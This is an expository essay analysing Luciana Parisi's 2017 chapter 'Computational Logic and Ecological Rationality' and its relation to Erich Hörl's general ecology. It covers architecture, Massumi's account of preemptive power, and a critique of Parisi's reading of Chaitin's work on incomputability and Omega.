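# Luciana Parisi's "Computational Logic and Ecological Rationality" (2017)

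## What does the chapter argue, and how does it answer Hörl's technological condition?

"Computational Logic and Ecological Rationality" is a philosophical essay by the cultural theorist Luciana Parisi. It is the second chapter of Hörl and Burton's *General Ecology* (2017), in which philosophers and media scholars extend the idea of ecology from nature to technology, politics and thought. Parisi argues that power today works less through fixed principles than through the unpredictable behaviour of matter, bodies and surroundings. She sees architects who treat wood and other materials as natural computers as part of the same development. Unlike them, she denies that computing is a natural process. She argues that algorithms make abstractions of their own, which go beyond what a programmer put into them and do not copy physical processes. She looks to this partial independence for a way to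 criticise a form of power that has already absorbed nature and feeling.

In 2017 Parisi was Reader (a British rank just below professor) in Cultural Theory at Goldsmiths, University of London, where she co-directed the Digital Culture Unit. She had written two books, *Abstract Sex* (2004), on biotechnology and desire, and *Contagious Architecture* (2013), on computation in the design of space. According to the collection's note on contributors, her research had since turned to the history of automation and to logical thinking in machines. The note also describes her as aiming for a "naturalistic approach to technology", which seems at odds with the chapter's argument against the naturalization of computation.

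Hörl and Burton trace the book to January 2013, when most of the later contributors met for two and a half days at the Ruhr University in Bochum. By then Erich Hörl, a German media philosopher, had edited a 2008 volume on the cultural history of cybernetics (the science of control and communication in machines and living things) and a 2011 volume on what he calls the technological condition. Hörl and Parisi's *Was heißt Medienästhetik?* (2013) ("What Is Media Aesthetics?") is a conversation printed in a German journal, so the two knew each other's positions well before the chapter appeared.

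An untitled introduction of about five pages sets out Parisi's whole argument, and four titled parts follow. "Digital nature" discusses designers who derive every form from a simple code. "Computational nature" turns to designers who take their rules from the material. "Ecological rationality" connects their work to an account of power by the philosopher Brian Massumi. The last and longest part, "Speculative reason", develops her alternative from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on randomness and Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy. She says in advance that she will not settle her questions with concrete cases, and the last part gives no example of a particular algorithm at work.

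The argument depends largely on how Parisi uses the words "algorithm", "deduction" and "induction". An algorithm is usually defined as a finite list of exact instructions for getting from an input to an output. Parisi accepts that algorithms are instructions but thinks this definition misses what happens when they run on large amounts of data. By deduction she means reasoning in which the general already includes the particular, so the premises already contain the result. A designer deduces when she calculates the shape of a roof from the equation of a curve. Induction moves by trial and error from particular cases to something general, as when a designer measures how strips of wood bend and uses the measurements to shape the model. Parisi uses "induction" more loosely than is usual in logic. She applies it to inference from observed cases, but also to programs that take in data from their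 surroundings, and even to a style of government that responds to local events instead of applying a law. She uses both terms mainly to argue that what algorithms do is neither deduction nor induction.

### The technological condition

Hörl calls the present state of culture the "technological condition" because he thinks technology no longer serves ends that anyone could state beforehand. For Aristotle, human technique completed what nature left unfinished and took its ends from nature. Later ages still understood a tool as serving someone's goal. Hörl, following the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, argues that this order broke down in the twentieth century and that the growth of technology has also made it plain that nature has no ends.

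Along with purposes, Hörl drops an old idea of meaning, in which a human subject gives sense to signs and uses technical things as mere means. Hörl takes from Félix Guattari, a French psychoanalyst and philosopher, the observation that many signs now work without meaning anything to anybody. Examples include software, equations and stock-market indices. A falling index can trigger a sale before anyone has read it. Technology therefore helps shape how things make sense at all. Hörl first set this out in the introduction to the 2011 volume, and part of that introduction appeared in English as *The Technological Condition* (2015).

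Hörl treats cybernetics as the condition of ecological thinking, which is a stronger claim than calling it a tool. The Italian philosopher Luca Fabbris draws this contrast in *Verso un’ecologia generale* (2021) by comparing Hörl with Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who in the 1960s described the Earth as a spaceship and humanity as its crew. For Fuller, cybernetics is a tool that helps the crew steer. Fabbris calls this an ordinary, restricted ecology merely stretched to the size of a planet, and he asks what difference it makes to treat cybernetics as a condition instead. One answer, suggested by Hörl's introduction, is that a century of control technology has already changed what people understand by an environment or a relation, so nobody can stand outside that history and simply pick up its tools.

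General ecology is Hörl's project for thinking under this condition. He notes that scholars now write of ecologies of attention, media, power and much else, and he thinks something real lies behind the fashion. He welcomes the way ecological thinking treats relations as coming first and the things related as arising from them. But he also suspects that this thinking grew out of technologies of control and still serves them. In *Die Ökologisierung des Denkens*, the German version of the introduction's first part, he calls the whole movement "far from unambiguous". He therefore intends general ecology both to affirm the turn to relations and to criticise it.

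The critical half concerns Environmentality. The word goes back at least to the 1990s, when the political theorist Timothy Luke used it for the management of life in the name of the environment. Hörl, who takes the idea from Michel Foucault and Massumi, uses it for a power that arranges surroundings instead of commanding individuals. For example, a road toll that rises with traffic changes drivers' behaviour without giving any of them an order.

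Hörl describes Environmentality as the third phase in a history of control. The first began around 1900, when flows of goods, energy and money in industrial economies had outgrown the old means of supervision. The American scholar James Beniger called the response a control revolution, and cybernetics extended it after the Second World War. The central problem in this phase was adaptation, and the typical device was the feedback loop, which lets a thermostat, for instance, correct its own output. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a second cybernetics turned to systems that learn and that organise and reproduce themselves. Its theorists still thought of the environment mostly as whatever lies outside a system. Since about 2000, in Hörl's account, sensors and algorithms, along with biological, nano- and geotechnologies, have spread the capacity to act throughout the environment itself. Control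 now means using ubiquitous technology to capture and adjust behaviour, feelings and relations.

Parisi gives a similar history of design, though it does not match Hörl's account exactly. She pairs early digital design, which builds forms from grids of cells that follow fixed rules, with the first cybernetics and deduction, and she pairs models of swarms with the second cybernetics and induction. But the feedback loop, Hörl's emblem of the first phase, corrects itself using what it measures, which in Parisi's terms is closer to induction than to deduction from axioms.

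The more telling difference is in how Hörl and Parisi view the present. Hörl sees mainly a new apparatus of capture, in which machines are a means of control. Parisi describes a "post- or neo-cybernetic phase" in which large bodies of data and the programs that process them begin to produce rules nobody wrote in advance. She sees the same machines as a means of control too, but thinks they may also offer a way out of it.

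### Two meanings of "ecological rationality"

Parisi and Hörl both use the phrase "ecological rationality", but they mean different things by it. Hörl takes it from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who used it in a 1985 book on whether modern society can adjust to ecological dangers. Luhmann's theory starts from the difference between a system and its environment. A system, such as an organism or an economy, exists by marking itself off from what surrounds it. Hörl reads this theory as an early sign of a change in reason. In his account, modern thought reduced the world's relations to a few and treated even those as secondary, and ecological rationality breaks with modern reason by taking their full number seriously. He also warns, as he does about everything ecological, that Luhmann's theory grew out of cybernetics and that nobody should mistake the new rationality for simple liberation.

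For Parisi, "ecological rationality" describes how a form of power operates. This power no longer deduces its decisions from general truths. It takes its rules from the behaviour of things it cannot predict, and it profits from their unpredictability. She writes that ecological rationality "can (and must) be questioned", and later speaks of rejecting it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the same term for yet another idea, the fit between a simple rule of thumb and the environment in which people apply it. Parisi's notes cite neither him nor Luhmann.

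Hörl's Environmentality covers much of what Parisi calls ecological rationality, but the difference in wording has consequences. Hörl's phrase names a gain in reason that has become mixed up with control, so a critic can try to separate the two. Parisi leaves no such gain to recover. If attention to relations, contingency and living surroundings is itself the form of reasoning through which power now operates, more of that attention will not help against it. This is a serious difficulty for a book whose editor wants to affirm the ecological turn as well as criticise it.

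### How Hörl reads the chapter

In his introduction, Hörl discusses Parisi's chapter first and says it marks the "programmatic beginning" of the collection. For him, the force of her analysis lies in the discovery that rationality itself has become ecological. Computing once meant deduction from axioms and was limited by the incomputable, the problems that no algorithm can solve. In his summary, an inductive kind of computing has now taken over, which calculates with the indeterminate and follows the movements of matter. He then reports that she objects to this as the rationality of environmental power and demands a theory that treats computation as wholly artificial.

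Much of this is accurate as far as it goes. Parisi and Hörl also have much in common. Both base their accounts of power on the same essay by Massumi and the same lectures by Foucault. Both think criticism has to work through technology rather than defend human meaning or an untouched nature against it. They also reject the idea that algorithms merely carry out orders.

Hörl writes that Parisi rejects "precisely this kind of ecological rationality", one which the history of power has held back. "This kind" implies that there is another, which Hörl describes some ten pages later. Discussing Cary Wolfe's chapter on biopolitics, he treats ecological rationality in Luhmann's sense as a remedy for bad thinking about life. Parisi does not distinguish between the two kinds. By doing so, Hörl turns her rejection of ecological rationality into a correction that can be made within general ecology.

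Hörl also quotes a sentence in which Parisi explains ecology as the capacity of an environment, made up of many overlapping layers, to generate new forms. He calls this approach "as original as it is comprehensive" and welcomes it as an account of what ecology might mean in general ecology. In the chapter, however, the sentence is part of her description of material computation, a design approach she goes on to oppose, in which a material's own behaviour is supposed to compute the form of a structure. Hörl says in his next paragraph that this turn to matter is also a problem for critique, but he still treats a definition from the position Parisi opposes as a contribution to his own project.

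Hörl and Parisi disagree more deeply about mathematics. In his opening pages, Hörl criticizes the present economy for reducing relations to ratios that it can calculate and exploit. He declares general ecology "diametrically opposed" to this "mathematics of relations" because mathematics, he argues, deals only with relations between terms already given, whereas the terms of a true relation first come about in it. Parisi looks for her critical resource in the mathematical reasoning he seems to rule out. In her account, the present form of power is escaped by a kind of reasoning that consists of rules, axioms and procedures, but whose rules can change during processing.

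Hörl draws too sharp a contrast between mathematics and relational thought. In category theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1940s, an object's relations to all other objects determine what it is, up to sameness of structure. Hörl might reply that the theory still posits its objects at the outset, but he would still need to qualify the contrast. Parisi also doesn't simply side with mathematics. She distinguishes algorithms from mathematical formulae and says that patterns result from a relation between algorithms and data. If she is right, computation contains a relation that produces its own terms, which Hörl would not expect.

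Hörl softens his position in a long note to the introduction. He criticises the view that technology is only applied mathematics, and he grants that hostility to mathematics has a history that needs examining. He adds that mathematics itself changes with technology, citing computation's shift from a deductive to an inductive logic, which has left axioms behind. This brings him closer to Parisi, but he misses her point. She does describe such a shift in architecture and government, but she says that computation itself has outgrown deduction without becoming inductive, and that its axioms have become experimental. She presents the shift to induction as the story that designers and those in power now tell about computing, whereas Hörl treats it as the history of computing.

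The chapter never mentions Hörl, so any answer to his technological condition has to be inferred by comparing the two texts. The answer is fairly clear on the question of purpose. Hörl describes a technology that has shed all given ends and revealed a general purposelessness. Parisi agrees that ends are not given in advance, but she keeps the notion of a final cause, the aim for the sake of which something happens. She argues that such aims arise within algorithmic processing as it unfolds, rather than being imposed from outside. Whether algorithms have aims in more than a metaphorical sense depends on her interpretation of Whitehead.

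Parisi also disagrees with Hörl about affect. Following Guattari, Hörl describes the new culture as one that appeals less to language than to affect, which moves bodies before they think. Parisi thinks present-day power operates most easily through affect. She wants a kind of thinking that forms concepts without being felt or conscious.

A change of wording illustrates the disagreement between Hörl and Parisi. In their 2013 conversation, they discussed her description of media as "immanent prehensors of data". Prehension is Whitehead's term for the way any real thing takes up and selects among data from other things. The English abstract also has the phrase "prehensive machines of the un-articulable and un-representable". When Hörl cites the conversation in *General Ecology*, the phrase becomes "machines of capture of the unsayable and unrepresentable". The change may come from translation,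 since Hörl's introduction was translated from German. Still, Hörl uses "capture" for what Environmentality does to people, while Parisi uses "prehension" for what might let algorithms exceed it.

Hörl says plainly that the next contributor, the French philosopher Frédéric Neyrat, is writing against the grain. Neyrat objects to the principle that everything is connected and answers that "every relation is founded on a separation". He argues that without some distance, nobody can refuse a technology or choose between possible worlds. Parisi also wants to separate things that the ecological view merges, above all computation and matter. But she finds the separation in automation, while Neyrat finds it in nature, which he wants to bring back as a detour between people and what they make. He complains that in a world without distance "automated reactions replace decisions".

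## What is ecological rationality, and how does architecture show it?

Parisi approaches ecological rationality through buildings. In her chapter in Hörl and Burton's collection, she discusses metal surfaces generated by a short code, then the wooden structures of the German architect Achim Menges, before turning to Massumi's account of power.

### Forms deduced from a code

Parisi's example of deductive design is the work of Haresh Lalvani, an architect who has made curved sheet-metal surfaces with the fabrication company Milgo/Bufkin since 1997. Lalvani is looking for a "morphological genome", a "universal code for mapping and manipulating any form, man-made or natural". Each "morph gene" covers a family of related parameters, and a single variable controls each parameter, just as a base is a single unit of DNA. A gene for folding, for example, might have one number for how many folds a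 sheet has and another for how deep they go. Even one number that can take any value yields infinitely many sheets, but Lalvani believes something bolder, that a finite number of such genes can specify all of the infinitely many possible forms.

Parisi sees Lalvani as close to the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who held that the universe is digital. Fredkin thought that space and time come in discrete units and that all of physics is the working of one enormous cellular automaton. His claim is much stronger than Lalvani needs, because Lalvani's code could produce good metal surfaces even if space were continuous. But both men start with a finite set of rules and derive the complicated world from it. Parisi calls this order of explanation deductive.

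A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together according to one fixed rule. The simplest kind has a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 30, a well-known example, sets

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. With zeros beyond both edges, a single 1 in a row of seven develops like this:

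```
0001000
0011100
0110010
1101111
```

For instance, the middle cell of the third row is 0 because that cell and its left neighbour were both 1 in the row above, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. On a wider grid, much of the pattern soon looks random, although the rule contains no randomness.

This is deduction in Parisi's sense, since the rule and the first row determine every later row. But the example does not fit her labels neatly. The pattern grows entirely from local interactions, a feature she calls "bottom-up" when discussing swarms. There are 256 rules of this type, because each of the eight possible neighbourhoods can lead to 0 or 1. A designer who runs all 256 and keeps a favourite is using trial and error, which Parisi counts as induction.

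### Swarms and force fields

Parisi follows the architect Neil Leach, who thinks that swarm models challenge the discrete logic of fractals and cellular automata. One of her examples is the American architect Greg Lynn, who lets forms develop within vector fields. A vector field assigns a direction and a strength to every point, as a wind map does, so a shape inside it bends and grows differently in different places. Another example is a 2008 design for the Taipei Performing Arts Center by the practice Kokkugia, in which the parts of the building are semi-autonomous agents that keep adjusting to one another. Their interaction produces the overall shape. Parisi says the properties of such designs are "emergent and not preprogrammed".

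That is true only in a weak sense. In a typical swarm program, each agent repeats a few fixed instructions, such as keeping a certain distance from its neighbours and turning when they turn. If the starting positions and all other inputs, including any random numbers, are the same, the program produces the same shape every time. Nobody could have predicted that shape just by reading the instructions, but the same is true of the later rows of Rule 30 and its formula. Even a program that rewrites its own instructions needs further instructions for doing so.

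So "inductive" can describe what guides the design, but not how the program runs. Lalvani starts from a general code, whereas a designer using a swarm model can enter measurements from a site, watch what happens and adjust the model. The difference is real but modest, and the surroundings enter the model only as numbers that somebody has chosen. Parisi makes the related complaint that swarm models blur the line between the continuous complexity of living things and the discrete steps of a computation.

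### Wood that computes

In Parisi's view, the blurring goes furthest in material computation. The name comes from *Material Computation*, an issue of the magazine *Architectural Design* edited by Menges (2012), which presents the approach as a way of "uncovering the inherent morphogenetic potential of materials", meaning their capacity to generate form. In a lecture with the same title, Menges defines computation as the processing of information, and by that definition both physical materials and digital machines compute.

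Menges (2010), in *Integral Computational Design*, discusses an older example, the Multihalle in Mannheim, a timber lattice roof from 1975 by Frei Otto and others that spans up to 60 metres. To find its shape, Otto hung up a net and let it settle under its own weight. Turned upside down, this shape gives a shell that doesn't bend under its own weight. Menges calls this material computation, as opposed to machine computation, because Otto relied on the physical model for the calculation. It is debatable whether a net really computes, since it was Otto who set the problem, built the model to scale and took the result as the shape of a roof.

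Parisi's main example is a research pavilion that Menges and his colleagues built from thin birch plywood at the University of Stuttgart in 2010. Fleischmann, Knippers, Menges and colleagues (2012) write in *Material Behaviour* that "material behaviour computes form". They object that digital design usually generates a geometry first and leaves the forces to a later engineering simulation, although geometry and forces are inseparable in a physical object. Parisi takes such statements to mean an "ontological merging" of computation and physical process, so that computing becomes something nature already does.

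Parisi traces the ecological side of this thinking to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and his idea of the *Umwelt*, the surrounding world as a particular organism perceives it and acts in it. In his best-known example, a tick's *Umwelt* contains little beyond the smell of a mammal, its warmth and the feel of its skin. Uexküll's influence is easy to document because Menges co-edited the architectural reader from which Parisi cites him. But an *Umwelt* belongs to a living thing with senses, which plywood is not. By describing the theory as covering "all human and nonhuman elements", Parisi makes it seem easier than it is to extend the idea from animals to building materials.

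She also says that material computation follows Uexküll rather than Darwin and explains form through physiology and energy instead of natural selection. Menges's method doesn't fit this description well. Menges (2011), *Simple Systems – Complex Capacities*, describes a program that produces generations of candidate structures, tests them, selects the most effective and crosses their data, with occasional mutations. He calls the stored data genotypic and the resulting structures phenotypes. The work that Parisi presents as the radical alternative to Lalvani's idea of a genetic code for form therefore still uses that idea.

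Her account of the pavilion also seems to combine several projects. Immediately after introducing it, she quotes Menges on "humidity-reactive behavior" and then on aggregates, loose grains that supposedly compute their own arrangement. Her notes cite pages 17 and 20 of the 2012 issue, which are from Menges's introduction. The issue covers the pavilion, "embedded responsiveness" and granular substances in three separate articles (pages 44–51, 52–59 and 74–81).

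The humidity remark almost certainly refers to the responsive wood. *HygroScope*, a project by Menges's Stuttgart institute, ICD, shows how such wood works. The wood absorbs and releases moisture from the air, and its properties differ along and across the grain, so a surface can change shape without sensors or motors. The pavilion used bent plywood to reach a stable structure. When the projects are described together, they can sound like a single building that finds its own form and then keeps adapting to the weather.

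### How much does the material do?

A lattice roof that Jian Huang and Minwhan Park developed in Menges's studio at Harvard shows the division of labour more clearly. They used a robotic water jet to thin wooden laths by different amounts along their length, so that each would bend differently. They then ran many physical tests to catalogue how the laths bent, and built the results into a program that computed the shape of the lattice and the data for cutting its parts. They assembled the lattice flat and raised it into its curved form by adjusting bolts in a wooden skin, in an order they had also computed.

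The wood contributes something here that a drawing program would miss, but it guides the design only after people have tested it, turned the results into numbers and written software to use them. Menges acknowledges this when he says that form comes from "parametric, rule based processes" and that the architect becomes the person who develops them. Parisi could take this as support for her argument. If matter needs so much abstraction before it can inform a design, computation isn't simply matter at work, and designers who talk as if it were are overlooking their own algorithms.

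It gives less support to her description of her opponents. She says that matter-oriented design reduces abstraction to "the fluctuating dynamics of matter", yet Menges distinguishes machine computation from material computation and is interested in how they interact. Her criticism fits the slogan "Material behaviour computes form" but mostly doesn't apply to the method behind it.

Parisi says that ecological rationality "invests in" the indeterminacy of matter, but in most of this work the designer is trying to get rid of the material's unpredictability. Huang and Park tested their laths so that they could predict how each would bend, and a humidity-responsive surface is useful only if it opens when it should. Loose grains would suit her argument better, because a heap can shift suddenly and the designer has to accept some of that unpredictability.

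### Massumi on power

Massumi (2009) is concerned with a more dangerous kind of unpredictability. *National Enterprise Emergency* begins with George W. Bush's visit to New Orleans three weeks after Hurricane Katrina, when he appeared as commander-in-chief and promised help from troops who had recently served in Iraq and Afghanistan. For Massumi, war and weather had become threats of the same form. Such a threat grows from small disturbances and can break out anywhere, and nobody can distinguish it from the ordinary background until it does.

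He starts from Foucault's 1979 lectures, which are also a source for Hörl's Environmentality. Foucault had earlier described disciplinary power, which trains individuals to meet a norm, and biopower, which manages the life of a population. Biopower relies on statistics to deal with chance. For example, no one knows who will die next year, but the number of deaths may be fairly steady. In 1979 Foucault described a form of government that would instead "act on the environment and systematically modify its variables". It regulates effects rather than causes, and it has to remain "open to unknowns".

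The 2009 swine flu shows why a government might address a threat's effects rather than its cause. Massumi traces the outbreak to industrial pig farming and world markets as much as to a viral mutation, and he thinks no one could isolate its cause. A government can still act on how the disease spreads and what it disrupts.

Preemption is an attempt to act even earlier, before a threat has taken shape. Since there is nothing definite to prevent, preemptive power has to set off its own events to take the threat's place. Massumi calls it "the cuckoo in the nest of naturing nature". His main example is the invasion of Iraq, which also shows the danger, because it set off a crisis that spread well beyond Iraq.

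Massumi uses Spinoza's term "naturing nature" for the force with which events arise before anyone has sorted them into natural and cultural. "Natured nature" is what a particular system, such as an economy or a science, then treats as given. Preemptive power tries to act on naturing nature, the conditions from which events arise.

According to Massumi, capitalism profits from the same instability. Bush called Katrina a "national enterprise emergency" and turned to private contractors and investors for the rebuilding. Massumi also cites a poll in which 68 per cent of American executives said neoliberal policies increased their risks, and notes that support for those policies was correspondingly high.

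Parisi's use of this article is hard to check because several of her notes cite pages such as 4, 6 and 34, while the article runs from page 153 to page 185. The passages on rationality and affect are on page 157, those on naturing nature on pages 164 to 166, and the discussion of preemption on pages 167 and 168. Her summary differs from these passages in some substantive ways.

Parisi reports that rationality "is surpassed and replaced by an affective field". Massumi clearly thinks a major shift is under way, but on page 157 he asks whether power might "tip from a rationality to an affectivity". Parisi also reads the phrase "naturing nature coming to cultivation" as describing naturing nature, when Massumi is defining natured nature. And she writes that patterns emerge from the "biosphere or noosphere", words that Massumi quotes from a sentence by Gilles Deleuze and Guattari that begins "There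 is no biosphere or noosphere".

The confusion about nature matters most. Massumi thinks there are as many natured natures as there are systems, and that the crises preemptive power creates often damage it. Because Parisi merges the two kinds of nature, power and nature look like one seamless whole, and she needs something outside nature to disrupt it. She uses the artificiality of computation. Massumi could hardly accept that answer as it stands, since he rejects the opposition between natural and artificial as a starting point.

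### From design to power

Parisi describes the relation between architecture and government in several ways. She calls material computation an "instance" of the ecological view of power and the "manifest image" of a technocapitalist culture. She calls the turn to physical processes in computing a "symptom" of a new logic of power. These claims differ because an instance of something is a case of it, a symptom is caused by it, and an image need only resemble it.

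There is a good case for a real link. If power now works by arranging surroundings, architecture is one of the ways it does so, because architects arrange surroundings. Money also connects the two. Parisi points out that material computation promises to save energy and resources, and Massumi names biotechnology as an industry in which capital already works directly on the emergence of life. Menges writes that computers can "instrumentalise material behavior", which is close to Parisi's charge of a "dynamic rather than mechanical instrumentalization of nature".

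On the other hand, a plywood pavilion doesn't govern anyone, whereas Massumi writes about armies, markets and populations under threat. Parisi names no government or company that took a technique from Menges or gave him one. The history also gives her little support, since Otto's roof in Mannheim took its form from a hanging net four years before Foucault's lectures. Designers could therefore learn from matter without the computational turn that she makes part of the new regime.

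Parisi's loose use of "induction" also makes design and government look more alike than they are. When Massumi says that preemptive power "induces" counter-effects, he means that it causes them, whereas a designer who generalises from tested laths is making an inference.

On this evidence, the chapter shows a similarity between Menges's architecture and preemptive power, but not a link. The comparison has some value, since Menges and the governments Massumi describes both prefer working with a process to imposing a finished plan on it. But a critic could reject everything Menges says about matter without affecting preemptive power. To show a link, Parisi would have needed a different sort of building, perhaps an office that tracks the people in it and adjusts light, heat and access to steer their behavior.

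## Does the theory of incomputability show that algorithms go beyond deduction?

Parisi needs a kind of reasoning found in neither Lalvani's codes nor Menges's wood, and she looks for it in the mathematics of what computers cannot compute. Her argument takes up about four pages of her chapter in Hörl and Burton's collection and rests mostly on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

Parisi begins with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that some problems have no algorithmic solution. In her account, Chaitin combined this limit with Claude Shannon's information theory and found that randomness is central to computing. She takes from him the claim that in every computation "the output is always bigger than the input". Processing adds patternless data, which she says Chaitin calls algorithmic randomness. If the output exceeds the input, the premises cannot have contained the result, so computation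 is no longer deduction. It becomes "experimental axiomatics", in which rules emerge as algorithms work on data. Parisi adds that it isn't induction either, because it happens inside an artificial "data environment" and does not derive from physical nature.

### The halting problem

Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But if a program is still running after a year, we can't conclude that it will run for ever, because it might stop the next day.

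Calude (2016), in *Lectures on Philosophy and Computation*, gives a short proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it stops. If such a program existed, it could be built into another program, Trouble, which takes a number N and examines every program up to N bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Trouble discards the programs that never stop, runs the others, finds the largest number that any of them prints, and prints double that number plus one. Writing down N takes only about log₂ N bits, and the rest of Trouble has a fixed length, so for a large enough N, Trouble is itself shorter than N bits. It is therefore one of the programs it examines, and it would have to print a number larger than the one it prints. This is impossible, so nobody can write the program that decides halting.

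The unsolvability of the halting problem limits deduction as much as computing. A run that stops is a proof that the program stops, because each step follows from the one before by a fixed rule. In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin (2015) follows the logician Emil Post in describing a formal theory as a program that generates theorems from axioms one by one. If a reliable theory could prove that each non-halting program never stops, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching the theory's theorems for a proof that it never stops. Formal proof and computation therefore share the same limit, and the halting problem gives no reason to think that algorithms go beyond deduction.

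### Randomness and Omega

Chaitin measures the randomness of a string x by its complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A million zeros and the first million digits of pi both have very low complexity, because a short program can print either. A string is random when no program much shorter than the string can print it.

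Random strings must exist because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but the number of programs with fewer than n bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1.

There are more n-bit strings than programs shorter than n bits, and each program prints at most one string, so at least one n-bit string has no program shorter than itself. With three bits, there are eight strings and only seven shorter programs, counting the empty one. The same counting shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least eleven bits shorter than itself. Most strings are therefore random or very nearly so, although, as Chaitin notes, one can almost never prove this about a particular string.

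None of this describes an event during processing. Chaitin writes that algorithmic randomness "concentrates on the result, not on the process by which it is generated". Parisi also treats "random or infinite strings of data" as incomputable, which conflates randomness with incomputability. Any finite body of data is computable, however random, because some program can contain the data and print it. Only something infinite, such as the complete list of answers to the halting problem, can be incomputable. Computers store and copy random data like any other data, and a well-compressed file is already close to random.

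Chaitin's best-known incomputable object is a number he calls Omega. Imagine tossing a coin for each bit that a computer reads as its program. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually stops:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The programs have to be self-delimiting, which means that no halting program is the beginning of another. Without this condition the sum could grow without limit, as readthis.wtf's *Notes on the Incalculable Real and Chaitin's Omega* points out. Chaitin (2006), in *The Limits of Reason*, gives a toy example in which only the programs 110, 11100 and 11110 halt. Omega is then 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, or 0.0011 in binary.

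One can approach a general-purpose computer's Omega from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the contributions of those that have stopped. Nobody can compute how close the total is to Omega. But someone who knew the first N bits of Omega could wait until the total matched them. She would then know that no program of up to N bits that was still running would ever stop, because if one did, the total would exceed Omega. She would have solved the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits. Chaitin says that solving it takes a program of about N bits, so no program much shorter than that can print the first N bits of Omega. Likewise, a theory whose axioms and rules fit into N bits can determine at most about N bits of Omega.

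Parisi's earlier essay, *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (2015), correctly describes Omega as definable but not computable. But it also treats Omega as Chaitin's name for algorithmic randomness in general, and says the letter refers to "the probability that this number is infinite". Omega is a finite number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many digits.

### Is the output always bigger than the input?

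If "bigger" means longer, the claim is false. Adding 57 and 68 takes four digits of input and gives three, 125, and a program that erases a file leaves none of it.

Parisi more likely means that the output contains more information, since she speaks of an increase in patternless data. But this contradicts the theory she takes it from. For any fixed computation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c,

where c depends on f but not on x. To see why, take the shortest program for x and attach the instructions for f. The result is a program that prints f(x), and it is longer than the original only by a fixed amount. (The inequality also follows from a theorem in Calude's lectures that compares different ways of describing a string.) So processing can add no more information than the instructions for f supply, and it often loses some. Nobody can recover 57 and 68 from 125.

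A program's output can grow enormously in length while gaining little information. Printing n zeros takes only the bits needed to specify n, about twenty for a million, plus a constant for the rest of the program. A short program can likewise print any of the random-looking rows of Rule 30 from its row number. A very short program can even print every string of a thousand bits, one after another, though nearly all of these strings are random. The complete list has low complexity, but picking out one particular string usually takes about as many bits as the string contains.

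The mistake may come from a comparison that Chaitin often makes. Chaitin (2003) likens a scientific theory to a program and the observations it explains to the program's output. A good theory is much shorter than its data, so in this case the output is bigger than the input. But such data are not random, because the shortest program for random data is about as long as the data. Parisi treats the difference in size as a sign of randomness, whereas Chaitin treats it as a sign of pattern.

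Her claim would also undermine the theorem she wants to build on. A short program cannot print many bits of Omega because its output cannot contain more information than the program and its input. If computing regularly produced more information than it received, this argument would fail. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, similarly argues that axioms cannot prove a theorem containing more information than they do. His claim is too strong if taken literally, since a short theory can prove that an enormous random number equals itself, but the limit on Omega does not depend on his claim.

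Parisi had already attributed the output claim to Chaitin in the 2015 essay, in almost the same words, and the claim has since appeared elsewhere. In *How many angels can dance on the head of a pin?* (2021), Lushetich names Parisi among the theorists of "alien" thought and writes that "data entropy" leads to algorithmic randomness. In an essay on the same subject for The Philosophical Salon, Lushetich explains data entropy as "the fact that the output always exceeds the input". The wording is close to Parisi's, but the essay cites Chaitin and Shannon and not Parisi, so a reader would naturally take the claim for a result of information theory.

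Parisi puts it better in a later article, *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality*, which describes a "temporal gap" between input and output. Computing does take time, and the halting problem means that there is no general shortcut for predicting what a program will do. But a result can be unknown in advance and still follow necessarily. For example, the prime factors of 8,633 can only be 89 and 97, even though somebody has to work them out.

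### New axioms

Chaitin offers Parisi a better argument. She attributes the phrase "experimental axiomatics" to him and cites *The Limits of Reason*, but the phrase does not appear in that article. She seems to have coined it from the titles of the article's last two sections, "New Mathematical Axioms" and "Experimental Mathematics".

In these sections Chaitin advises mathematicians that if some facts do not follow from anything simpler, they can include them in a theory only by adopting them as axioms, much as physicists adopt a law because it accounts for their observations. He calls this attitude "quasi-empirical", a word he borrows from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, but calculations had confirmed it up to 10¹⁴. He also asks whether computer scientists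 should adopt as an axiom that P is not equal to NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check, and he thinks that in effect they already had.

Crowell (2006), in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, notes that Chaitin, in his own book, calls his interpretation controversial among philosophers. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) bases Omega's importance on its mathematical properties because such disputes don't affect them. Chaitin's theorem also does not by itself justify his advice. The bits of Omega behave like tosses of a fair coin, so the earlier ones give no hint of the next, whereas the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is a pattern that has held in every case checked. The theorem proves that irreducible facts exist, but not that Goldbach's conjecture is one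 of them. Chaitin concedes that recognising such facts is the problem, and he ends by saying that nobody yet knows how serious incompleteness is.

Chaitin also leaves the choice of axioms to people. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, which Parisi cites, he calls programming languages formalisms "for computing and calculating, not for reasoning". But this is an opinion, and none of his theorems rules out a program that adopts axioms. A program could check Goldbach's conjecture for billions of numbers and then, as instructed, add it to the axioms it uses to derive further results. If the conjecture does not follow from the old axioms, the program has reached a conclusion it could not have deduced from them.

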